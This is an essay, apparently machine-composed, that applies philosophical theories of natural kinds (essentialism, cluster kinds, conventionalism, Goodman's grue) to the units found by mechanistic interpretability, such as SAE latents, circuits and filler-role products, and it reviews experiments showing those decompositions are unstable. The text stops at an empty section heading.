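# Natural-kind criteria for the units of computation in trained neural networks

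## Parts of a trained network and what philosophers call natural kinds

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by finding parts inside it and working out what each part contributes. Philosophers of science have an older, similar problem. Chemists sort matter into elements and biologists sort organisms into species, and philosophers ask whether such groupings follow divisions that already existed or ones that people imposed. Groupings that follow existing divisions are called natural kinds. Philosophers have proposed several criteria for recognising them, and the parts that interpretability researchers report are an obvious place to apply those criteria, though hardly anyone has done so.

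### What a trained network consists of

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its smallest working element, the neuron, takes in numbers x₁, …, xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and an adjustable constant b, and applies a fixed function f to the sum (a common choice turns negative sums into zero). The neuron's output, called its activation, is a = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next.

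Training begins from random weights, which a number called the seed determines. An algorithm runs examples through the network, measures the errors, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces them, and repeats this a very large number of times. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with each input. No engineer chooses the procedure that the final weights carry out.

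Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token's position, which every layer reads and adds to. Besides neurons, each layer contains attention heads. For a given position, a head selects the relevant earlier positions and copies information from them. The list of activations at one position is a vector, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, so one can speak of directions in that space.

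Every part of a trained network is open to inspection. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes interpretability as a natural science whose objects are both artificial and formal, so researchers have the complete equations but still need experiments to learn what the equations are doing. The typical experiment is an intervention: the researcher changes an internal state, for example by setting an attention head's output to zero, and observes the effect on the network's answer.

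### The candidate units

Here, a unit is a set of components or activation patterns in a network that researchers treat as one thing with one function. Researchers first favoured the neuron, partly by analogy with neuroscience, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) reproduces an example from an image classifier in which the images that most activated a single neuron resembled cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by some thirty researchers, reports that attention heads are polysemantic too. Whole layers are too coarse to use instead.

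Researchers then turned to directions, which are patterns spread over many neurons. Directions might work where neurons fail because, according to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more properties than it has dimensions if each property occurs rarely. It gives each property its own direction, with a little interference between directions. To find the directions, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE). For an activation vector h, the SAE computes numbers z₁, …, z_m, with m usually much larger than the number of dimensions, and reconstructs the vector as h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + … + z_m d_m. It is trained to reconstruct h accurately while keeping most of the z's at zero, so that only a few directions dᵢ are in use at once. Each pair of a number zᵢ and its direction dᵢ is a latent.

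The reconstruction is far from perfect. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers inserted an SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI, and the model's predictions became as bad as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The latents therefore leave out a good deal of what GPT-4 was using.

The largest candidate is the circuit, a set of connected components that together produce a given behaviour. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines a circuit more strictly, as the minimal part of the network's computation responsible for a task.

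*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes four uses of the word "feature", for a neuron, a linear direction, an SAE latent and a component of a circuit. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, trace a further ambiguity to two aspects of representation. Sometimes "feature" means the thing inside the network that does the representing, which philosophers call the vehicle, and sometimes it means the property of the input that the network represents, which they call the content. "The Golden Gate Bridge feature" could mean either. The difference matters here because two networks might represent the same content with quite different vehicles.

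### Parthood and sameness

The parthood question is whether certain components in one network form a single unit. For example, a language model should continue the sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bottle to" with "Mary". Researchers worked out the mechanism by which a small model does this, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) counts the result among the field's best-supported findings. Some components detect that a name has occurred twice, some suppress the repeated name, and others move the remaining name to the output. One could call the whole assembly a single unit, the circuit for indirect objects, or one could call it three units that happen to work together on sentences like this one. If the name-moving components turned out to do the same thing in sentences with no repeated name, the case for three units would be stronger.

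The sameness question is whether two units are of the same kind. Induction heads are the standard example. If token A was followed by B earlier in a text, an induction head raises the probability of B when A appears again. Suppose two networks trained from different seeds each contain a head that does this. The two heads might be instances of one kind, as two hearts are, or they might be different solutions that resemble each other in the respect the researcher chose to measure. The universality hypothesis, as *Unboxing the Black Box* states it, is that similar features and circuits recur across tasks and models, which presupposes some standard for "similar".

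Deciding what counts as one unit does not settle which units belong to the same kind, and the reverse is also true. The architecture defines where an attention head begins and ends, so someone could accept each head as one unit and still be unsure whether two heads belong to the same kind. Someone could also be confident that two networks contain name-moving machinery without being able to say which components belong to it.

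### What it means to call a kind natural

Gold and the things within three metres of a desk are both definite groupings, but only gold lets us generalise from one member to others. If a chemist finds that one sample of gold dissolves in mercury at room temperature and resists most acids, she can expect the same of other samples, wherever they come from. If she finds that one of the things near the desk is flammable, she has no reason to expect that the others are. *Natural Kinds* (Khalidi 2024) makes the same point with "round and green things", which include Granny Smith apples and some tennis balls and have nothing in common except being round and green.

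Usefulness in inference is only a sign that a kind is natural. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), to call a kind natural is to claim that the grouping reflects the structure of the world rather than what people want or do. Philosophers add further conditions and argue about most of them. Members should share natural properties, the kind should support induction, perhaps it should figure in laws, and perhaps kinds should nest inside one another without partly overlapping. Some also require sharp boundaries, like the one between chlorine, which has 17 protons, and argon, which has 18, with no atom in between.

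The parts of a neural network are not disqualified as natural kinds because people built the network, since "natural" describes the grouping, not where the grouped objects came from. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* allows elements made in a laboratory as candidates. Khalidi goes further in his book chapter *Cognitive Kinds*, where he lists artificially intelligent systems among the human products that scientists study and that seem no less real than their "natural" counterparts.

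The opposing view is conventionalism, which holds that our own choices at least partly set the boundaries of kinds. Weak conventionalists think our actual classifications probably miss whatever real divisions exist, because science is not good enough to find them. Strong conventionalists think there are no such divisions. The distinction applies well to networks. A researcher who distrusts SAE latents may believe that the network has true parts but that SAEs are a poor instrument for locating them, or may doubt that "true parts" refers to anything. Better instruments could address only the first concern.

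### Essences, and the trouble with species

Essentialism, the most demanding account of natural kinds, holds that each kind has an essence, a property that every member must have and nothing else can have. Most essentialists add that this property must be intrinsic (a thing has it regardless of its relations to other things) and must explain the other properties that members share. For gold, the essence is having atomic number 79. The philosopher Saul Kripke used imagined cases to argue that the connection between a kind and its essence is necessary. Something that looked exactly like gold but had a different atomic number would not be gold. And if the yellow colour of gold turned out to be an optical illusion, we would conclude that gold had never been yellow, not that there had never been any gold.

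Biological species were once the model examples of natural kinds, but they do not fit the view that a kind is defined by intrinsic properties that all and only its members have. Evolution creates two difficulties. First, no intrinsic property belongs to all the members of a species and only to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, for which no gene sequence belongs to all the flies and only to them. A species can also lose its typical traits over time without a new species arising. Second, intrinsic likeness is not enough for membership. An animal that evolved independently on a distant planet and matched a cat in every detail would not be a cat, because it would share no ancestors with cats.

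Some essentialists confined natural kinds to physics and chemistry. Others let relations such as descent count as essences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to the second view because an essence is supposed to explain why members of a kind are alike, and descent doesn't do this reliably. Huskies and border collies, for example, share ancestors but differ a great deal.

A neuron has an essence of sorts, its place in the formula for a layer, but that essence doesn't explain what the neuron responds to, which is what researchers want to know. For induction heads, an essentialist would need to find some arrangement of weights that all of them have and no other head has. But heads can presumably perform the copying strongly, weakly or only on certain tokens. If so, there is no gap between induction heads and other heads like the one between chlorine and argon, and researchers would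 have to choose the cut-off. Essentialism therefore looks like the wrong standard for learned units, for much the same reason that it was wrong for species.

Several accounts took its place:

- Richard Boyd proposed that a kind is a cluster of properties that some mechanism keeps together, with no single property required.
- Matthew Slater dropped the mechanism and asked only that the cluster be stable enough to support inference from some of its properties to others.
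- Khalidi treats kinds as nodes in causal networks, meaning properties whose presence systematically brings about others.
- John Dupré's promiscuous realism accepts many cross-cutting classifications as equally natural, so long as members share objective similarities.
- Michael Ghiselin and David Hull denied that species are kinds at all and regarded each as a single scattered individual with organisms for parts.

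Biologists who compare organs, meanwhile, have long relied on homology, sameness through common descent.

### Three things "real" can mean

An interpretability researcher who calls a unit real may mean that it is independent of the method that found it, of the investigator's aims, or of human concepts. Philosophical definitions tend to combine these claims. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for instance, describes realism as existence independent of our classificatory practices, conceptual schemas, beliefs and values. For networks, it is useful to separate the claims because the evidence for each is different.

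Independence of method means that other techniques, or the same technique with other settings, would draw the same boundary. Sharkey and colleagues report an apparent failure of this criterion. SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally had no good latent for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text did. The model may still have a refusal direction that the first SAEs missed, but the finding rules out treating one SAE's latents as the list of the model's units. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) makes the more general point that SAE features are not a unique decomposition.

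A unit's boundary is independent of aims if investigators with different goals would draw it in the same place. Williams and colleagues doubt that anything meets this standard. They regard decompositions as explanatory tools shaped by the goals of an inquiry, so someone trying to control a model's outputs and someone trying to detect deception may rightly divide the same network differently. Khalidi argues in *Cognitive Kinds* that human interests determine which causal structures we attend to but do not alter those structures. If he is right, a unit can be real even if researchers picked it out to serve their own purposes.

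A unit is independent of human concepts if it exists whether or not people have a concept that matches it. The best example is a small transformer trained to add numbers modulo a fixed number, as one adds hours on a clock. A person would add and then subtract the modulus if necessary. The network instead learned to represent each number as a rotation and to combine rotations with trigonometric identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect. People already knew the mathematics, so the example shows independence from how humans do the task more than independence from human thought altogether. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) discusses the possibility that some internal computations have no faithful description in natural language.

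The opposite danger, mistaking a human concept for a unit the network uses, is common. In what Sharkey and colleagues call concept-based interpretability, the researcher starts with a human concept and searches the network for something that corresponds to it. The search can succeed merely because activations correlate with the concept. The bias toward human concepts also appears outside this technique. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists as a working assumption of many researchers that circuits implement algorithms people can understand to some degree.

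Evidence that a unit is independent in one sense may not show that it is independent in the others. If ten versions of an SAE with different settings all produced the same latent for French text, that would be decent evidence that the latent doesn't depend on the settings. But all ten would still have been trained to reconstruct activations from few directions, and someone would have picked out the French latent because French is a category people care about.

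### Freiesleben's case against concepts in single neurons

In work published in 2023, Timo Freiesleben, a philosopher at Tübingen, examined the view that networks succeed because they learn human concepts, and that they store those concepts in individual units. He thought machine-learning researchers had accepted this view too readily. By units he mainly means neurons and channels, which are groups of neurons that apply one filter across an image. His evidence comes mostly from image classifiers.

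His argument depends on a two-part definition of representation. A part U of a model represents a concept C if U is active when the input is an instance of C (coactivation), and if removing or manipulating U takes away or changes the role that C plays in the model's predictions (functional role).

Freiesleben grants that networks probably learn some human concepts. Parts of a network trained on one task work well on others, which would be surprising if the network had learned only accidental features of its training data. A technique called TCAV also finds directions in activation space that separate, for example, images containing red from images without it. Moving an image's activations along that direction changes the classifier's output for fire engines. Adversarial examples are evidence on the other side. For instance, a classifier labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after someone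 adds noise that humans can't see. Freiesleben infers that networks learn a mixture of human and non-human concepts.

Freiesleben is much more sceptical about storage. The most systematic evidence for concepts in single units came from network dissection, in which David Bau and colleagues compared the image region where a channel was most active with the region a human annotator had marked as showing a concept. The score is the area of overlap divided by the combined area of the two regions. Freiesleben points out that the best examples shown scored only about 30%, that the threshold for saying a unit detects a concept was 4%, and that even in the most favourable network only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit. In that network, up to 37 units matched "airplane". Removal experiments gave little support to the functional-role condition either. Removing units lowered performance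 on the affected class by about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. When other researchers trained networks with a penalty on units that respond selectively to one class, performance could improve.

Most of this holds up as an argument against the neuron, but the step to the 37 airplane units is weaker. Freiesleben expects that removing all of them would likely do only minor damage, but he cites no experiment that did so, and if the units are redundant, removing a few would tell us little about removing all of them. His evidence that networks learn human concepts comes partly from directions, while his evidence that they do not store them comes from neurons and channels. So the argument does not count against directions, SAE latents or circuits, and he leaves open that networks store concepts holistically. Both of his conditions also start from a human concept. A neuron that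 reliably tracked some texture for which people have no concept would fail his test but might still be a good unit.

### How little has been written on the question

Freiesleben lists "natural kinds" among his keywords, and near the end he wonders whether networks could learn the natural kinds of science, if there are any. He means kinds of thing in the world that a network might represent. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) similarly discusses whether networks discover the factors that generate their data or construct useful stand-ins. Little published work addresses the separate question of whether the units inside a network themselves fall into natural kinds. Williams and colleagues come close to it, but they draw on the philosophy of mechanisms rather than theories of kinds. Anyone who wants to know whether induction heads are a natural kind has to apply accounts that philosophers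 developed for elements, species and minds, and cannot cite Boyd or Dupré for the answer.

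## How one network can be divided in different ways

Experiments since 2025 have mostly found that dividing the same network with different tools, or with the same tool started from a different seed, gives different units. Many interpretability researchers have hoped that each network has a single list of true features that anyone who looked carefully enough would find, and these results are evidence against that. If such a list existed, there would be one right way to divide the network, and the only difficulties would be practical.

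### The strong feature hypothesis

The strong feature hypothesis holds that a network's computation is made up of one true set of features. It claims that all of the network's representations are directions in activation space, and that each direction has a meaning a person could understand in isolation, such as "Arabic text". If both claims are right, a long enough list of features would describe the whole network. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that some ambitions for AI safety seem to depend on this hypothesis. For example, someone who wants to list all of a model's features and use the list to confirm that the model will never lie is assuming that there is a single correct list.

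There is much better support for the weaker claim that networks represent some properties as directions, and that moving the activations along those directions often changes behaviour in sensible ways. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts this claim but argues against the strong one.

One of his objections is that nobody knows what a simple feature would be. For example, it is unclear whether "dog" is simple or a compound of breeds, and whether a network that represents both dogs and greyhounds should have two features or one feature with variations. Larger dictionaries don't settle this. With enough latents, an SAE could give every piece of training data its own latent, which would reconstruct the activations very well without explaining anything.

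Smith also doubts that every internal variable has a meaning in terms of the input or output text. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, and it would be hard to work out the counter's purpose just by looking at which inputs make it large. He ran into something similar when he used SAEs to study how small language models handle relative clauses. Several latents seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural, but they seemed to have a more specific role when he looked at the examples that activated them most across the whole dataset.

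Smith's most far-reaching objection draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A chess player might store the rule for how knights move explicitly, or might have a collection of habits that together produce correct knight moves, with no part that represents the rule. Some knowledge has to be tacit, because a system that consulted an explicit representation for everything would need a second one for how to use the first, and so on without end. Smith's example is DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero. If it chooses a move because of a deep search through possible continuations, the reasons may not be explicitly represented anywhere in the system.

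If much of a network's knowledge is tacit, no catalogue of its features is complete. That wouldn't make the catalogued features arbitrary, and Smith doesn't claim it would. He suggests that researchers may be wrong to treat features as primary, and that circuits could be the primary objects, with features as a by-product of some of them.

### SAEs of different sizes

Smith mostly argues about what we should expect, whereas Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) ran experiments in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity by comparing SAEs with different numbers of latents.

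To test for completeness, they trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, and moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, a method they call SAE stitching. The SAEs had between 768 and 98,304 latents. If the smaller SAE reconstructed the activations better with the new latent, that latent had supplied something missing, and if it did worse, the latent duplicated something already there. The result depended largely on cosine similarity, which measures how closely two directions line up (1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular). Latents with a similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller SAE tended to improve reconstruction. One of them, in the SAE with 1,536 latents, responded to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the 768-latent SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3.

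Researchers tested whether the latents of an SAE with 49,152 latents were atomic by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, to rebuild each latent's direction from a few parts. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, another language model picked the correct latent from five candidates 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

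Training favours compounds like this in large SAEs because it rewards having few latents active. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. Six latents are enough to cover every coloured shape, with two active at a time. Nine latents, one for each combination, also work, with only one active at a time. Training therefore pushes a large SAE towards "blue square" and away from "blue" and "square".

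For someone who believes in real units, incompleteness is a less serious problem than the failure of atomicity. Chemists in 1850 had not yet found many of the elements, but gold was still an element. The evidence that atomicity fails is less clear, though. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the larger SAE's directions. Breaking a direction into parts also doesn't show how the network uses it, since later layers might still respond to the Einstein direction as a whole. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models, and they say they are unsure whether canonical units exist.

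### The same SAE with a different seed

To test uniqueness, Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. The SAEs had the same settings and saw the same text in the same order, differing only in seed. Latents have no natural order, so they used an algorithm that pairs the latents of the two SAEs to maximize their average similarity. Each latent has one direction that the SAE uses to detect it and another that it uses in the reconstruction. They did the pairing once with each direction and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7, both times.

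By this definition the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For a pair with 131,000 latents each, trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Some of these unshared latents were interpretable, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 on an automated test of accuracy. Larger SAEs shared a smaller fraction of their latents, and SAEs trained for longer shared a larger fraction. SAEs of an older design also shared more than those of the now popular TopK design, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations.

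Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale to find out what the disagreements had in common. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, again differing only in seed. For each latent in one SAE, they estimated the probability that it reappears as the fraction of the other 95 SAEs that contain a latent with a similarity of at least 0.7. The average was about 0.75, noticeably higher than Paulo and Belrose found, perhaps because the SAEs were smaller. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, but about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

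Removing unstable latents damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing stable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to compensate for their being active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable ones). Unstable latents also tended to respond to spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions and in 11% of those for stable latents.

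Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable directions in one sparse autoencoder (SAE) rarely matched those in another, but the region of activation space that they spanned did recur. Similarly, two people can describe positions on the same blank sheet of paper with axes that point in different directions. The researchers also built artificial data from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 of the directions crowded into a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly from every random seed, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. So an SAE can be unstable even when the underlying structure is fixed.

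The researchers don't claim that all instability in language models has this cause. The recurring region is also much larger than a plane. The unstable directions spread over roughly 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones, and regions of that size would overlap a good deal by chance. A classifier provides better evidence that the region is specific. The researchers trained it to recognise unstable directions in one SAE, and it worked about as well on another, though it was far from perfect on either.

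### Random networks and random dictionaries

Latents are said to be good units because people can describe what activates them and they reconstruct activations well. A null test checks whether such measures mean anything by applying the same method where there are no learned units to find, using either a network with random weights or a dictionary of random directions, and seeing whether the results look as good.

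Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the weights of Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights and trained SAEs on the randomised models. A language model described each sampled latent, then tried to judge from the description whether highlighted words in a text activated that latent. Scores for trained and random weights overlapped in the largest model, but trained weights scored higher in the smallest models. When the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred, scores fell to about chance, which shows that the test could still detect failure.

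One likely explanation is that the text supplies much of the structure. A word normally enters the network as the same pattern each time, and random layers scramble that pattern without destroying it. A latent that responds only to "Tuesday" is easy to describe and requires no learning in the network. Heap and colleagues found that latents from the random models were active on one or a few distinct tokens at every depth, while those from trained models covered a wider range in later layers. So part of an SAE's dictionary may reflect the language rather than the network, and we can't identify that part by checking which latents are easy to describe.

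Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the dictionary instead. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google, and on Llama 3 8B, but froze part of each SAE at its random starting values. In one version the latents' directions could not change at all. In another they could move a little, up to an angle of about 37 degrees, and in a third the researchers froze the part of the SAE that decides when a latent is active. The frozen SAEs did nearly as well as ordinary ones on the standard tests:

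| What the test measures | Ordinary SAE | Frozen SAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance of the activations that the SAE explains | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well a description predicts when a latent is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well a few latents pick out a given concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How precisely a researcher can edit what the model knows | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results cast doubt on the tests, but it's less clear what they mean for the latents. If ordinary and frozen dictionaries get the same score, the score is not evidence for or against the ordinary one.

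Reappearance across seeds is a better test of latents than description scores. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, a much smaller fraction of latents reappeared across seeds, although descriptions of the latents could still score highly. This is a single comparison on a small model, but it gives some reason to think that latents that reappear reflect something the network learned.

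### Circuits and algorithms

If Smith is right that circuits may come before features, researchers might do better to look for circuits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the field's usual criteria pick out a single circuit and a single algorithm. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

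Some researchers find a circuit first and then interpret it. To imitate this approach, the team ran every possible subnetwork separately and kept the 85 that got every answer right. For each one, they searched for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, whose values always matched the activations. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit.

Other researchers began with an algorithm and looked for it in the network. XOR has many formulas, including "A or B, and not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The researchers took two formulas and looked for groups of neurons that behaved like their intermediate steps. To test a group, they ran the network on one input, replaced the group's activations with those from another input, and checked that the output changed as the formula predicted. They found 159 ways of matching neurons to steps that passed perfectly,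 including some for each formula. In total, the network had 45,702 explanations, most of them incompatible because they proposed different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on more logic gates at once lowered the number, but only up to about four gates. The researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

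The numbers are somewhat less alarming than they look. The circuits did not have to be minimal, so a circuit and the same circuit with a superfluous connection can count as two, which the stricter definition in *Unboxing the Black Box* would rule out. Showing that a subnetwork computes XOR in isolation also doesn't establish that it does so in the intact network. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, under which an explanation would have to account for all of the network's states and justify whatever it leaves out, but they don't show how many of the 45,702 would meet them. They report that preferring the sparsest explanation doesn't single one out. They acknowledge that toy networks may differ from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to vanish at scale should explain why.

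### Fillers and roles

SAEs assume that an activation is a sum of directions, and that assumption may itself be wrong. If a network represented a sentence by adding up directions for its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would come out the same. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that the parts are products. Each element of a structure is a filler (here "cats") and each position is a role (here "subject"). Both have vectors, and the network combines them by multiplying every number in one by every number in the other. If the vector for "cats" were (1, 2) and the vector for "subject" were (3, 1), their product would contain the numbers 3, 1, 6 and 2. The representation of the whole is

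W(f₁⊗r₁ + f₂⊗r₂ + …) + b,

where each f is a filler, each r is its role, ⊗ is the multiplication just described, and W and b are a matrix and a vector that stretch, rotate and shift the result. "Cats" as subject and "cats" as object now differ, and a simple calculation can recover which filler has which role.

To test this, the researchers trained a separate model of exactly this form to imitate a network's activations, then replaced the network's own activations with the model's output. The network's behaviour largely survived, both in small networks that manipulated lists and in seven large language models. They looked most closely at GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, on arithmetic, logic, code and language. They could also edit the representations. After they changed the role of "clever" in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as though it had read "the doctor helped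 the clever lawyer".

McCoy and colleagues think it unlikely that the network represents a sentence as a sum of directions, with one for cats as subject and another for cats as object, because it would need a separate direction for every word in every position. They also found that their model, when fitted on sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, still gave the right representation for sentences in which it was. If they are right, a latent for "cats as subject" resembles the blue-square latent, a compound that the method treats as a single thing.

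The filler-role product is a serious rival to the direction as a unit, with some reservations. The researchers choose which fillers and roles to try, and their four domains are ones that people have long described in symbols, so the method is most likely to find structure where a human would put it. They also acknowledge that other mathematical schemes can bind elements to positions. A close fit shows that the products are a good approximation, but another scheme might fit equally well.

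### Does it follow that no division is real?

A sceptic could argue that because many divisions of the same network pass the same tests, none of them follows real boundaries. If one did, it would have done better on the tests than the others. On this argument, the strong conventionalist is right about networks.

Tests don't always favour the correct decomposition when there is one, as another experiment by Korznikov and colleagues shows. They built artificial activations by adding up directions from a list of 3,200, with about 20 in use at a time and some far more common than others. They then trained four types of SAE on the result. Each type explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true directions and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%. Decompositions can therefore tie because the test fails to distinguish them, though the experiment doesn't show that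 real networks have true features.

A network can also have several divisions because the same structure can be written in different ways. Paulo and Belrose note that shuffling the order of an SAE's latents changes its table of weights but not its features. Similarly, the matrix W in the filler-role proposal lets networks stretch or rotate the same products differently while sharing the same underlying structure. Méloux and colleagues compare their results to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world with different quantities but make identical predictions. For ordinary mechanical systems, a standard transformation converts one version into the other, and many physicists would call them a single theory. But not all explanations of the XOR network are equivalent in this way. The two formulas above always give the same answer but go through different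 intermediate steps, so we can still ask which steps, if either, the network takes.

In other cases, rival divisions differ in quality but the test is too weak to show it. Interpretability scores could not separate stable latents in a trained network from latents in a random one, but reappearance across seeds could. Quality may not have a single scale, however. In the experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, SAEs of the older design had almost no unstable latents (0.3%, against 9.8% for a TopK SAE of similar sparsity), but they explained less of the variance (83% against 89%). Someone has to decide how much reconstruction to give up for a given gain in stability, which lends some support to weak conventionalism.

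The remaining possibility is that a real unit exists but is coarser than the ones researchers were comparing. If SAEs trained from different seeds find different directions that span the same region, the region is the better candidate. This explanation is easy to misuse, because any two decompositions will match if we make the units coarse enough. All 96 SAEs match at the level of the whole activation space, but that is uninformative. A coarser unit is useful only if it excludes part of that space, and a region with 60% of the dimensions doesn't exclude very much.

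The sceptic's conclusion would be plausible only if a network had divisions that cannot be translated into each other, do equally well on every test anyone can devise, and share no informative coarser structure. The XOR network comes closest of the cases here, but it was tested only with the methods in common use, which the researchers who found this case think are too lenient. Even a clear case would establish this for only one network and one behaviour.

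### Treating the unit as a hypothesis

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* argues that researchers tend to assume that whatever they are studying is organised at the level where their method gave promising results. It recommends treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis. Researchers should specify which behaviour they want to explain, then look at neighbouring levels. Someone who finds a neuron that seems to encode a piece of information should check whether the other neurons also carry it, and someone who finds a pattern across a population should check whether a few neurons would be enough. In a neuroscience example of the first check, researchers could still tell what task an animal was doing from activity in its prefrontal cortex after they excluded the neurons that individually responded to the task.

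The same approach could be used on an unstable latent, although the paper doesn't work through this case. The unit could be the latent's direction or the plane (or larger region) around it. If the unit is the direction, removing it should have an effect that removing other directions in the plane doesn't. If the unit is the plane, the choice of direction should matter little, and removing the whole plane should affect the same behaviour in every SAE that finds it. This test doesn't require deciding beforehand whether SAE latents are the true features of networks.

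The paper also recommends revisiting the choice of unit after working out how the parts interact, to see what stays the same when seeds or other conditions change. It gives the recurring subspaces as an example. The procedure isn't guaranteed to end with one unit. Directions might turn out to be right for one behaviour of a network and regions or circuits for another, and the procedure has no rule for choosing between them.

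## Projectibility: whether findings about a unit carry over to new cases

Philosophers use "projectibility" for the degree to which findings about the examined members of a group hold for the unexamined ones. Suppose a researcher switches off an attention head on two hundred sentences and the model stops copying in nearly all of them. If she calls the head an induction head, she expects the same to happen in other sentences. Most accounts of natural kinds require some projectibility, and on one account being natural is nothing more than being projectible. When two rival units both pass the available tests, one sensible way to choose is to ask which lets us infer more about untested cases.

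### Green and grue

Nelson Goodman argued in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that we cannot tell from observations alone which properties to project to new cases. Every emerald examined so far has been green, so we expect the next one to be green. Goodman invented a rival property, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, say 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is therefore grue as well as green, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green". If the grue claim were true, emeralds first examined in 2030 would be blue. Nobody expects this, but it is hard to say what is wrong with the inference.

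The definition of "grue" mentions a date, but Goodman argued that this doesn't set it apart from "green", because which definitions mention a date depends on which words we start with. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before 2030 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise.

Goodman's answer was entrenchment. People have made a great many predictions using "green", or other words for the same things, and none using "grue". When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well but conflict about new cases, Goodman held that we should prefer the one whose terms people have used more in past predictions. This makes good reasoning depend partly on the history of our language, which many philosophers have found hard to accept.

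Quine's "Natural Kinds" (1969) appealed to similarity instead. Two green emeralds are more alike than two grue ones would be if only one were green, so green emeralds form a kind, and a projectible predicate is one that is true of all and only the members of a kind. Quine admitted that the general notion of similarity was scientifically doubtful. He attributed the success of our sense of similarity to natural selection, since animals that grouped things badly would have made bad predictions and left fewer offspring. He expected each science to replace this inborn sense with better standards of its own, as chemistry does when it compares molecules.

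Neither answer helps much with neural networks. Humans did not evolve a sense of which activation patterns are alike, and interpretability is too young to have many well-entrenched terms. The 0.7 similarity threshold that researchers used to match SAE latents, for example, has no long record of successful predictions.

### A grue-like unit in a network

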